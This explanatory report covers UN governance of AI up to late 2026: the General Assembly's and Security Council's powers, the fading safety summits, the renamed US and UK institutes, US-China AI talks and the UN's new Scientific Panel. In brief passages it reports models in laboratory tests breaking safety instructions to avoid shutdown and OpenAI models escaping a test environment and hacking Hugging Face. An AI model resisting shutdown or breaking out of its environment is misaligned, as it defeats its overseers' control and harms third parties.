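# The United Nations and the global governance of AI after the retreat of national AI safety diplomacy

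## What powers does the United Nations have over AI?

The United Nations (UN) is an organisation of 193 states, founded in 1945 to keep the peace and help governments cooperate on economic, social and humanitarian problems. It has no regulator for artificial intelligence (AI) and cannot license, inspect or fine companies that build AI systems. In 2025 its members created a scientific panel to review the evidence on AI and a yearly meeting of governments to discuss how to govern it. Most of the UN's older organs can only make recommendations. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, now opposes both the panel and the meeting, so the UN's influence over AI depends a good deal on which powers it can use without American consent.

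### Frontier AI and why it crosses borders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These models write, program and reason about science, and they increasingly work as agents that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. A few companies make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot in China.

In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN's new body of 40 experts, published figures on this concentration. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private firms made 91% of these models. The United States held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China held 15%. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. ASML in the Netherlands (lithography machines), TSMC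 in Taiwan (manufacture of the most advanced chips) and Nvidia in the United States (chip design) each have 80% or more of their markets. AI's users, by contrast, are spread across the world, and more than a billion people talk to an AI system every week.

AI safety means preventing severe harm from AI systems, whether through misuse, accident or loss of control. Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

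Misuse is the clearest example of an AI risk that crosses borders. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone in the world can then download the model and remove its safeguards with further training, and the developer cannot see or stop this. The panel thought poorer countries were more exposed to such misuse because they have fewer defences.

The panel reported that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and cited laboratory tests in which models broke their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. Laboratory tests are weaker evidence than real-world accidents, but a government whose hospitals or banks run on a foreign model cannot easily judge how much weaker, because most states, in the panel's assessment, depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. This dependence probably explains much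 of the support for a UN role among countries with no AI industry of their own.

### The General Assembly

All 193 members sit in the General Assembly, and each has one vote. Under Articles 10 and 13 of the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, the Assembly may discuss any matter within the Charter's scope, start studies and make recommendations. Its recommendations to governments on AI are not legally binding. The Assembly has firmer powers over the UN itself. It approves the budget and divides the cost among members (Article 17), and a member that falls two full years behind on its dues can lose its vote (Article 19). It can also set up subsidiary bodies (Article 22).

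Drafts usually pass first through one of six main committees, in which every member state has a seat. The two that matter for AI are the First Committee, which handles disarmament and security, and the Second, which handles economic and financial questions, including digital technology for development. The full Assembly must still approve the draft, but the result rarely changes because the same states vote both times. When the First Committee approved two drafts on military AI in 2025, by 166 votes to 5 and by 115 to 8, the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* called approval by the full Assembly "almost certain".

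Most Assembly decisions need a simple majority of the members present and voting. Budgets, elections to the main councils and recommendations on peace and security need two thirds. Abstentions do not count as votes. Diplomats usually prefer to avoid a vote. If nobody objects when the chair asks, the text passes by consensus. Any delegation can prevent this by asking for a recorded vote.

How often a text goes to a recorded vote depends on its subject. The United Nations (2025) counted recorded votes on 49 of 63 texts in the First Committee's 2025 session. Texts on economic questions used to need recorded votes less often. At the 2024 session, by the United Nations' count, the Assembly adopted 39 resolutions from the Second Committee and needed recorded votes on only eight.

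The General Assembly made its first decisions on AI by consensus, but a later one went to a recorded vote. Its first AI resolution, a United States-led text of March 2024 on "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, passed without a vote, as Mishra (2024) reported in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. The resolution that created the panel and the dialogue was also adopted by consensus, in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Six months later, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's 40 members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favour, 2 against (the United States and Paraguay) and 2 abstentions.

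In November 2026, the Second Committee voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian draft supporting the two bodies, over objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). EconoTimes reports 47 abstentions, while the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ reports 42 in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). The committee voted on 12 of the 13 texts before it that day, so AI was not the only subject of disagreement.

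A vote of 79 to 57 is enough to pass a recommendation, but 79 votes are only 58% of those cast, short of the two thirds that a budget would need, and 41% of the membership. This matters more for a text with no legal force than it would for a law, because a recommendation influences governments, if at all, through their belief that nearly everyone supports it. With 57 votes against, no government could believe that about this one.

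### The Security Council

The Security Council is the only UN organ that can give governments orders on peace and security. It has 15 members, and under Article 25 of the Charter all UN members agree to carry out its decisions. A substantive decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it.

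The Security Council must first determine that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists (Article 39). It can then order members to cut trade, communications or diplomatic relations (Article 41), and if that fails it can authorise force (Article 42). The General Assembly cannot bypass the Council, because it must refer to the Council any question of peace and security that requires action (Article 11).

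Nothing in these articles excludes AI. The Council has discussed the subject since 2023, and in November 2026 the Microsoft executive Frederick Humphries told it that the median time from the discovery of a software weakness to a working attack is now under 24 hours, EconoTimes reported. The Council could legally find that a particular AI system threatens the peace and order every state to stop supplying its makers with chips, but the two countries whose companies build nearly all frontier AI can both veto such a decision. It is therefore easiest to imagine the Council using its powers against an armed group or a small state that shelters a criminal operation.

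### The Secretary-General and the agencies

The Secretary-General heads the UN's staff and may bring to the Security Council any matter that he thinks threatens the peace, but he cannot give orders to governments. His influence over AI has come from setting up an advisory body on AI in 2023, recommending the 40 experts whom the Assembly appointed to the panel, and proposing a global fund to help poorer countries build AI capacity.

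The UN's specialised agencies are separate organisations, each with its own treaty, members and budget, linked to the UN by agreements (Articles 57 and 63). The UN can make recommendations to coordinate their work but cannot direct them. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) allocates radio frequencies, publishes mostly voluntary technical standards and runs AI for Good, an annual summit in Geneva. UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, produced the first global text on the ethics of AI in 2021.

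The Charter appears to allow the UN to study and discuss AI, as the panel and the dialogue do. Article 13 tells the General Assembly to start studies that promote cooperation in the economic, social and educational fields, and Article 55 commits the UN to seeking solutions to international economic and social problems. These articles make it hard to sustain the American representative's claim, at the February 2026 vote, that the two bodies are a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The objection would be much stronger against an attempt to regulate AI. Article 2 bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except for the Security Council's enforcement measures. Licensing a company in California looks like such a matter unless the United States agrees by treaty to share authority over it.

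### Soft law and treaties

Soft law usually means principles, codes and resolutions that states endorse without taking on a legal duty. Everything the General Assembly has adopted on AI is soft law. It is quick to write and easy to revise, and governments sometimes copy it into their own statutes, which do bind people. A government that does not act on it risks, at most, damage to its reputation.

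A treaty is a written agreement that creates legal duties only for the states that join it. Governments first negotiate and adopt a text. A state then signs it, which signals that it intends to join and obliges it not to undermine the treaty in the meantime. The state takes on the full duties when it ratifies the treaty, giving its final consent through its own constitutional procedure. In the United States, the president needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate to ratify. The treaty enters into force once the number of states specified in its text have ratified it.

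A treaty adopted by the General Assembly can take decades to enter into force. The Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 by 158 votes to 3, but the treaty is still not in force because it requires ratification by 44 named states. These include the United States and China, which have signed but not ratified it.

A majority of states can open a negotiation but cannot bind those that stay away. The UN's tax talks are another example. In 2024 African states brought the Second Committee a text to start work on a UN tax convention, which the committee approved with 125 votes in favour (United Nations, *Concluding Its Session, Second Committee Approves 4 Resolutions, 2 Decisions*). The United States walked out of the talks early in 2025. The other states continued, but whatever they agree will not apply to the United States.

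### Four things the UN can do about a technology

The UN's first power is to assess evidence. In climate science, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which two UN bodies founded in 1988, reviews published research so that governments can argue about policy from the same facts. The Scientific Panel has a similar task for AI. It competes for attention with a report from outside the UN, commissioned by the nations at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's panel, also leads that report. More than 100 experts contributed to its latest edition, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The UN can assess evidence without any great power's permission, but it needs information to do so. According to the Scientific Panel, government experts mostly see the test data that developers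 choose to share.

The UN can also convene governments. The 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro brought together more than 170 of them and opened the climate convention for signature. The equivalent for AI is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. It competed with other meetings held within about six weeks. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), AI executives joined the leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies at their summit in France, and the ITU held its own summit. The UN has scheduled the second Dialogue for New York in May 2027.

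Setting norms is slower. The Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a recommendation in 1948. Its contents were not turned into two treaties until 1966, and those took another ten years to enter into force. Like the declaration in 1948, the Assembly's 2024 resolution on AI and UNESCO's 2021 text are recommendations that have not yet become treaties.

Finally, the UN can host a treaty or an agency. Its environment programme ran the talks that led to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Under the UN Charter, the Economic and Social Council, a body of 54 elected members, may draft conventions and call conferences (Article 62), and the UN may start negotiations for a new agency (Article 59). The UN has done neither for frontier AI, although people have long proposed an AI counterpart to the International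 Atomic Energy Agency.

The February 2026 vote showed that the UN can start an assessment over American opposition, and the same majority could call a meeting or adopt a norm. But a treaty on frontier AI would leave out nearly all the companies that develop it if the United States and China did not join.

### Timeline, 2021 to 2026

- November 2021: UNESCO's members adopt the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence.
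- October 2023: The Secretary-General sets up his advisory body on AI, and the G7 issues a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, the Hiroshima Process.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- March 2024: The General Assembly adopts its first resolution on AI, without a vote.
- September 2024: The Council of Europe opens its AI treaty for signature, and UN members adopt the Global Digital Compact, which promises a scientific panel and a dialogue.
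- February 2025: The United States and the United Kingdom decline to sign the joint statement of the Paris AI summit.
- 26 August 2025: The Assembly creates the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue by consensus.
- 12 February 2026: The Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members, with the United States voting against.
- 16–20 February 2026: India hosts the AI Impact Summit, in which the think tank BISI, in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), saw a first chance for the Global South to lead.
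- 1 July 2026: The panel publishes its first findings, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.
- 6–7 July 2026: The first Global Dialogue meets in Geneva.
- November 2026: The Second Committee approves the Russian draft on the panel and the dialogue by 79 votes to 57; РАПСИ expects the full Assembly to take it up in December.

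## How far have the major powers retreated from AI safety diplomacy?

AI safety diplomacy means the summits, joint statements and links between national institutes through which governments have dealt with severe AI risks since 2023. It has not quite collapsed. Governments no longer use the summits to reach agreements about severe risk, and the United States rejects international oversight of AI on principle. But American officials began talks with China about AI risks in September 2026, and the American and British institutes, which have been renamed, still test frontier models. Governments built this diplomacy outside the UN, so if it did collapse, the UN's bodies would be most of what is left.

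### The summits from Bletchley to Delhi

Britain focused the Bletchley summit almost entirely on frontier AI. Vice-President Kamala Harris represented the United States, and China sent a vice-minister of science and technology. Later hosts widened the subject, and the wording of the main texts shows how far it moved. All of these texts are soft law.

| Summit | On severe risk | Main subject | Who endorsed the text |
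|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", above all through cyber attacks and biotechnology | Risks of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Models might help people make chemical or biological weapons, or might "evade human oversight" | Safety, innovation and inclusion | 27 countries and the EU; China attended but did not sign |
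| Paris, February 2025 | No passage on catastrophe or loss of control; AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy" | Access, jobs, energy use, market concentration | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India; the United States and Britain refused |
| Delhi, February 2026 | No passage on catastrophe or loss of control; support for "secure, trustworthy and robust" systems through voluntary measures | Access, development, skills | More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China |

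The ministers at Seoul made the most detailed commitments. They agreed to work on thresholds, meaning the point at which a model's abilities would pose a severe risk unless its developer took precautions, and they wanted proposals ready before the next summit. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu from China, separately promised to publish their own thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Several companies did publish such policies. The governments adopted no common thresholds at Paris, so each company was left to decide how much risk to accept.

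The United States and Britain gave nearly opposite reasons for refusing to sign the Paris summit declaration. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," Vice-President JD Vance told the summit, and he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. The British government complained that the text was vague about global governance and did too little on national security. Some commentators suspected that Britain's real reason was to avoid antagonising the United States, which the British government denied. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, partly shared the British complaint and called the summit a missed opportunity.

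The United States did sign the declaration at Delhi a year later, but Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, used the same summit to repeat that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The government could do both because the declaration commits nobody to anything. Companies also promised less than before. At Delhi they agreed to share data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages, which is useful but much weaker than a promise to hold back a dangerous model.

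The number of endorsements roughly tripled between Bletchley and Delhi while the content on severe risk disappeared, so attendance is a poor measure of how well this diplomacy is going. Switzerland, which is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, could put severe risk back on the agenda, but the United States would probably not sign a text that repeated the Seoul language.

### The British and American institutes

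In the week of the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. Both countries dropped "safety" from their institute's name in 2025.

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, a few days after the Paris summit. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Severe risks had been the institute's main concern from the start, so it dropped only a secondary subject. It also continued to work on the risk of losing control of AI systems. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund, with partners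 in other governments and in industry, for research into making AI systems do what their developers intend.

The American change went deeper. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI still makes voluntary testing agreements with developers and evaluates models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Lutnick also gave it the jobs of examining foreign models for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence, and defending American technology against "burdensome" regulation by other governments. In its best-known early study, CAISI judged the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than American ones.

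Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model, and neither could before 2025, so the renaming did little to weaken the testing. It did change what the Americans can do abroad, because their officials' job now includes fending off foreign regulation. They can compare test methods with their British or Japanese colleagues, but they are unlikely to negotiate limits on what companies may build. In December 2025, members of the network of institutes formed in late 2024 also renamed it, replacing "safety" with "measurement, evaluation and science". The United States remained a member, and the joint testing continued.

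### The American case against global governance

The White House set out much of its case in July 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan*, a strategy for keeping the country's lead in AI. In it, officials complained that international bodies, including the UN and the G7, had favoured burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Two months later, at a Security Council debate on AI, Kratsios rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" and put his trust in "the independence and sovereignty of nations".

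The United States had not yet ruled out all work on AI through the UN. The day before that debate, Trump told the General Assembly that he would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, using an AI verification system. He said he hoped the UN would play a constructive role.

A year later, Trump was less open to international AI governance. On 22 September 2026, he told the UN General Assembly that his government would have nothing to do with a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as Kovac reported in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (2026). He acknowledged that "we have to be careful", but said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution".

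Slower growth is a reasonable objection to some proposals. An international licence for each new model would take time, and the leading country would lose the most by waiting. The objection is weak against the Scientific Panel, whose reports delay nobody. Trump has likened people who warn about AI to those who warned about global warming, which he falsely calls a hoax, and this comparison may better explain the American vote against the panel. In climate policy, treaties followed a UN science panel, including the Paris Agreement, which Trump has taken the United States out of twice. Someone who thinks that sequence was a mistake has a reason to oppose an AI panel from the start, even one with modest powers.

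Sovereignty is the argument with the widest appeal, since most governments dislike foreign inspectors. Applied evenly, it would also protect the European Union's right to regulate American models sold in Europe. CAISI's instructions to resist foreign regulation suggest that the administration applies the argument selectively. In practice, the principle seems closer to exempting American companies from any rules that Washington did not write.

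The administration also holds that it already has the powers it needs at home. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly and give independent evaluators full access. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him, while Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, called the fears overblown. Trump replied on social media that the existential threat was a "hoax" and that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). He added that his administration had "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, and mentioned Amodei by name.

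The threat was credible. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the administration had stalled the release of the company's Mythos model, Roytburg writes. So the United States does control frontier AI, sometimes harshly, but it does so through its own decisions about particular companies. Other governments have no say in those decisions and no assurance that the next president will make similar ones. American criminal law is also of little use against a developer in Hangzhou.

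Rivalry with China shapes the American position. Trump told the General Assembly that whoever masters AI first wins. In November Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks. A lead may well help against an attacker, but it does not prevent accidents in the leader's own laboratories. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software.

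China's public position sounds quite different. On 23 October 2026 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). A month earlier, however, the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had called for binding safety measures for advanced AI, and Roytburg reports that neither China nor the United States supported the call. China's record on the summit texts shows no obvious pattern. It signed at Bletchley, Paris and Delhi but not at Seoul. So far China has mostly called for rules in general, which is easier than backing a particular proposal that would bind its own companies.

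### The dialogue and the incident channel

Trump gave his "globalist scheme" speech on a Tuesday. Xi Jinping began a state visit to the United States the next day, and by Friday night the two governments had a two-part agreement on AI, which the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). One part is a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, due to meet next by November. The other is a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Berkowitz quotes both in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

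Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not machines cleverer than people. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), describes the same dialogue, November date and channel, but uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. The difference is harmless in itself, but slightly discouraging because the dialogue is meant to prevent misunderstandings.

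The dialogue had begun a few days before the summit. At trade talks in New York that September, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led a first conversation on AI, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV reported in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). China's commerce ministry described the conversation as part of the two countries' trade consultations and said follow-up would go through the same channel, according to Global Times's *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

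It is unusual for a finance minister and a vice-premier to lead talks on AI safety. The Biden administration sent officials from the National Security Council and the State Department to meet Chinese diplomats for AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. Those talks achieved little, and the two sides announced no second round. The finance minister and vice-premier have more authority than the officials who met in Geneva, and they see each other often. But they are also negotiating tariffs on about $30 billion of goods, and at the September summit their leaders extended the trade truce by only two months. If the truce failed, the AI talks could easily end too.

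Some people have compared the incident channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. An annex to the hotline memorandum specified the teletype machines at each end, the cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a backup radio link. No public document describes the AI channel in comparable detail. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would count and what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later these points were still unclear, and the United States and China had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

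The Hugging Face incident shows why these details matter. OpenAI, which owned the models, knew first, and the victim was another private company. For a warning to reach Beijing, OpenAI would have to tell the American government promptly, an official would have to judge the event serious enough, and the government would have to be willing to tell a rival that it had lost control of a powerful system. At each step, somebody would have a reason to wait. A written list of events that both sides must report would remove some of that discretion, but the public statements don't contain one.

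When Trump agreed to the alert system, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). In his speech, he had rejected control by an international body. The agreement is more consistent with that position than it first appears, because a telephone line to one rival controls nobody, needs no treaty and gives third countries no vote.

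The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), though the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the working-level contacts as "an effort to make that stability more durable". That seems a fair description of the aim, but whether the effort works depends on the follow-up, and the November meeting was the first chance to find out.

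### Did the November dialogue take place?

Trump and Xi certainly discussed AI in November. Whether their officials held a separate round of the dialogue is much less clear.

Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", ChinaTechNews.com reported. Such an exchange would have been new, because the two countries have no regular way of comparing safety tests. On 17 November, EconoTimes still described the talks as due.

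The leaders met on 19 November, alongside a summit of Pacific economies. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue or published any exchange of testing practices. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the two governments may have counted the leaders' meeting as the November round. Either way, the dialogue has not yet produced the kind of public result Bessent described.

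The one notable statement from the meeting came from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He described the agreement in different ways, saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions", that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no major operation should begin "without a human being involved".

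The first of these promises would cover a drone that picks its own target, while the other two would cover only major operations, and Bessent did not say what makes an operation major. "Involved" is also vague. An officer who approves a list of a hundred computer-generated targets in a minute is involved in the decision, but few people would say that he controls it. Udinmwen pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the agreement would work in practice.

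The Chinese account is more general. Xi called on both countries to step up contacts, guard against AI risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control, according to state news agency Xinhua's Russian-language report, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026). Xinhua's English report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), adds that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". The plan could in principle include AI commitments later.

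In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written summaries of the meeting. If Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement correctly, it covers far more kinds of weapon but uses the word "involved" instead of "control". A cabinet member's interview is also a weaker record than two matching official texts. The two sides could easily fix this by publishing one agreed sentence.

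The US and China still compete over chips. On the Monday before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Export controls remained in dispute after the meeting, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Bessent insisted that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". His view has a precedent: Washington and Moscow negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while building more of them, though they had already held years of detailed talks. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could say more about the dialogue and the channel.

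### Where the work of the summits went

The clearest loss is the attempt by a large group of governments to agree on what counts as a severe risk and where to set the limits. Ministers began this work at Seoul, but no later summit finished it. The European-led call of September 2026 was an effort to revive it, but without the United States or China.

Discussion of incident warnings and human control of weapons has moved into talks between Washington and Beijing. This has advantages, since these two governments are the most likely to misread each other in a crisis, and two parties can agree faster than 28. But the September agreement does not oblige either government to warn other countries, even if an American or Chinese model ran out of control and broke into hospital networks in Germany or Kenya. Outsiders also cannot tell whether either government has used the channel between them.

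Technical work has survived best. The institutes still test models and compare methods, and scientists still produce the international safety report that began at Bletchley, although the United States withheld its backing from the 2026 edition. This work has lasted partly because it requires little of governments. A test result can inform a decision to delay a model, but under the present arrangements the company or its home government makes that decision. The results also reach few countries directly. The institutes' network consists of nine countries and the European Union, and does not include China.

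## How did the UN build its own AI bodies?

A group of experts proposed the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in a 2024 report for the Secretary-General. The group made seven recommendations, and governments turned these two into UN bodies within a year. In the negotiations, governments gave the panel fairly strict rules on conflicts of interest but removed nearly every way for the dialogue to produce an agreed text. A global fund, the most expensive of the other recommendations, still does not exist.

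### What UNESCO and the ITU had already done

UNESCO's members adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It covers 11 policy areas, from data and health to gender and the environment. It states that governments should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that people should not hand life-and-death decisions to machines. But it is not legally binding, and China endorsed it without giving up its vast network of surveillance cameras. The United States was not a UNESCO member when the Recommendation was adopted. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

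The Recommendation has probably had more effect through UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, a questionnaire that covers a country's laws, skills, data and infrastructure and leads to a report on what is missing. Chile was one of the first countries to finish an assessment, and in 2024 its government revised the national AI policy and sent Congress an AI bill. The bill sorts AI systems by risk, much as the European Union's AI Act does, so UNESCO was not the only influence. An outside assessment is useful to a ministry with two people working on AI, but it does not test any models and would have little effect on a developer in California.

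The ITU started its AI for Good summits in 2017 to promote uses of AI in fields such as health and farming. By 2025 the summit had a day for governance. *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025), by the day's two chairs, reports more than ten thousand participants from around 170 countries and lists ten points, including that powerful models need robust risk assessments. The statement gives the chairs' own view, so no government agreed to any of it. The summit's main practical effect has been to bring officials from countries without an AI industry together with companies and regulators.

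The ITU's technical standards can change industry practice a good deal when companies need them. Phones from different makers can play the same video partly because of compression standards the ITU helped write. Its AI standards mostly cover telecoms networks and multimedia, and companies can ignore them. A frontier model runs just as well without a safety standard, so its maker has less commercial reason to adopt one.

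### The Advisory Body's seven recommendations

In October 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres appointed 39 people from 33 countries to the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence and gave them a year to propose how the world might govern AI. They came from several professions and served in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024.

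Its best-known finding is a count of who had been left out. The Advisory Body took seven AI initiatives from outside the UN:

- the principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and of the G20 (both 2019)
- a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI
- a G7 ministers' statement of 2023
- the Bletchley and Seoul summit declarations
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's treaty

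Only the G7 members took part in all of them, and 118 countries took part in none. The 118 included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group, 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, and none of the 29 in its Western group.

The count slightly exaggerates the exclusion because it includes the G7 and the G20, which outsiders cannot join at will. The Advisory Body also left out the UNESCO Recommendation and the General Assembly's own resolutions, which nearly every country had endorsed, and disclosed the omission in a footnote. The exclusion was still real, because the smaller groups did much of the detailed drafting. For example, the EU's AI Act defines an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD, and Kenya's government had no part in choosing them.

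The first two recommendations were for a scientific panel and a policy dialogue. The panel would write an annual report on AI's capabilities and risks, quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and extra reports when new risks appeared. The dialogue would meet twice a year so that governments could compare their rules and voluntarily report serious AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies.

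Two more recommendations dealt with technical rules. The main standards bodies had published 3 AI standards by 2018 and 117 by mid-2024, but had not agreed on definitions of words such as "fairness" and "safety". The Advisory Body therefore proposed a standards exchange, which would keep a register of definitions and look for gaps in the standards. It also proposed a global framework for AI training data, with common standards on where data comes from and model contracts for sharing it across borders.

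The Advisory Body wanted poorer countries to have a network of training centres that would share expertise, data and computing power, and a global fund to help pay for them. It added that the fund would not guarantee access to advanced computing, which even rich countries struggle to get. Its last recommendation was a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General, to coordinate work on the other six.

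### Why the Advisory Body did not propose an agency

Under its terms of reference, it had to consider a new international agency, and it decided against one for the time being. Its consultations suggested that nobody had yet made the case for a body with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It also wanted proposals that the UN could carry out within about a year.

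The Advisory Body doubted the usual comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nuclear energy depends on particular materials, and states control much of what is needed to produce it. AI, by contrast, is a loose term for many techniques, and private companies hold much of the most powerful technology. Civil aviation was not a close match either, because regulators can usually tell a civilian aircraft from a military one, while hospitals and armies can use the same general-purpose model.

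The report listed developments that could change the answer: the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, systems that investigators cannot trace to any person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. The Advisory Body also conceded that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to emerge. Waiting for such developments is hard to reconcile with that warning, so it proposed that experts keep watch to prevent governments from being taken by surprise. That works only if the experts can raise an alarm quickly, which makes the later negotiations over the panel's mandate more important than they look.

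Guterres has since come closer to asking for firmer governance. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he urged governments to start talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

### Two resolutions and a compact

While the Advisory Body was working, the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI. The United States led the first, adopted on 21 March 2024 (78/265), which is mainly about making AI safe and protecting human rights. It calls on governments and others not to use AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. It also covers the gap between rich and poor countries, which is the whole subject of China's resolution of 1 July 2024 (78/311). China's resolution calls for training, infrastructure and technical help for developing countries. It also calls for a fair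 and non-discriminatory business environment, which is easy to read as a complaint about American chip export controls.

Both resolutions had well over a hundred co-sponsors and passed without a vote, and each of the two powers supported the other's text. Both leave out military AI, and neither created a body or a budget. The agreement was real, but governments could support safety in March and access in July without giving anything up.

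UN members first promised to create AI bodies on 22 September 2024, when they adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to the wider Pact for the Future. They decided to establish a scientific panel on AI and to start a global dialogue on AI governance. They also asked the Secretary-General to report on voluntary ways to fund AI capacity in poorer countries, encouraged standards bodies to work together, and set up a working group on data governance. The Compact came only three days after the Advisory Body's final report, but diplomats had been able to read an interim version since December 2023.

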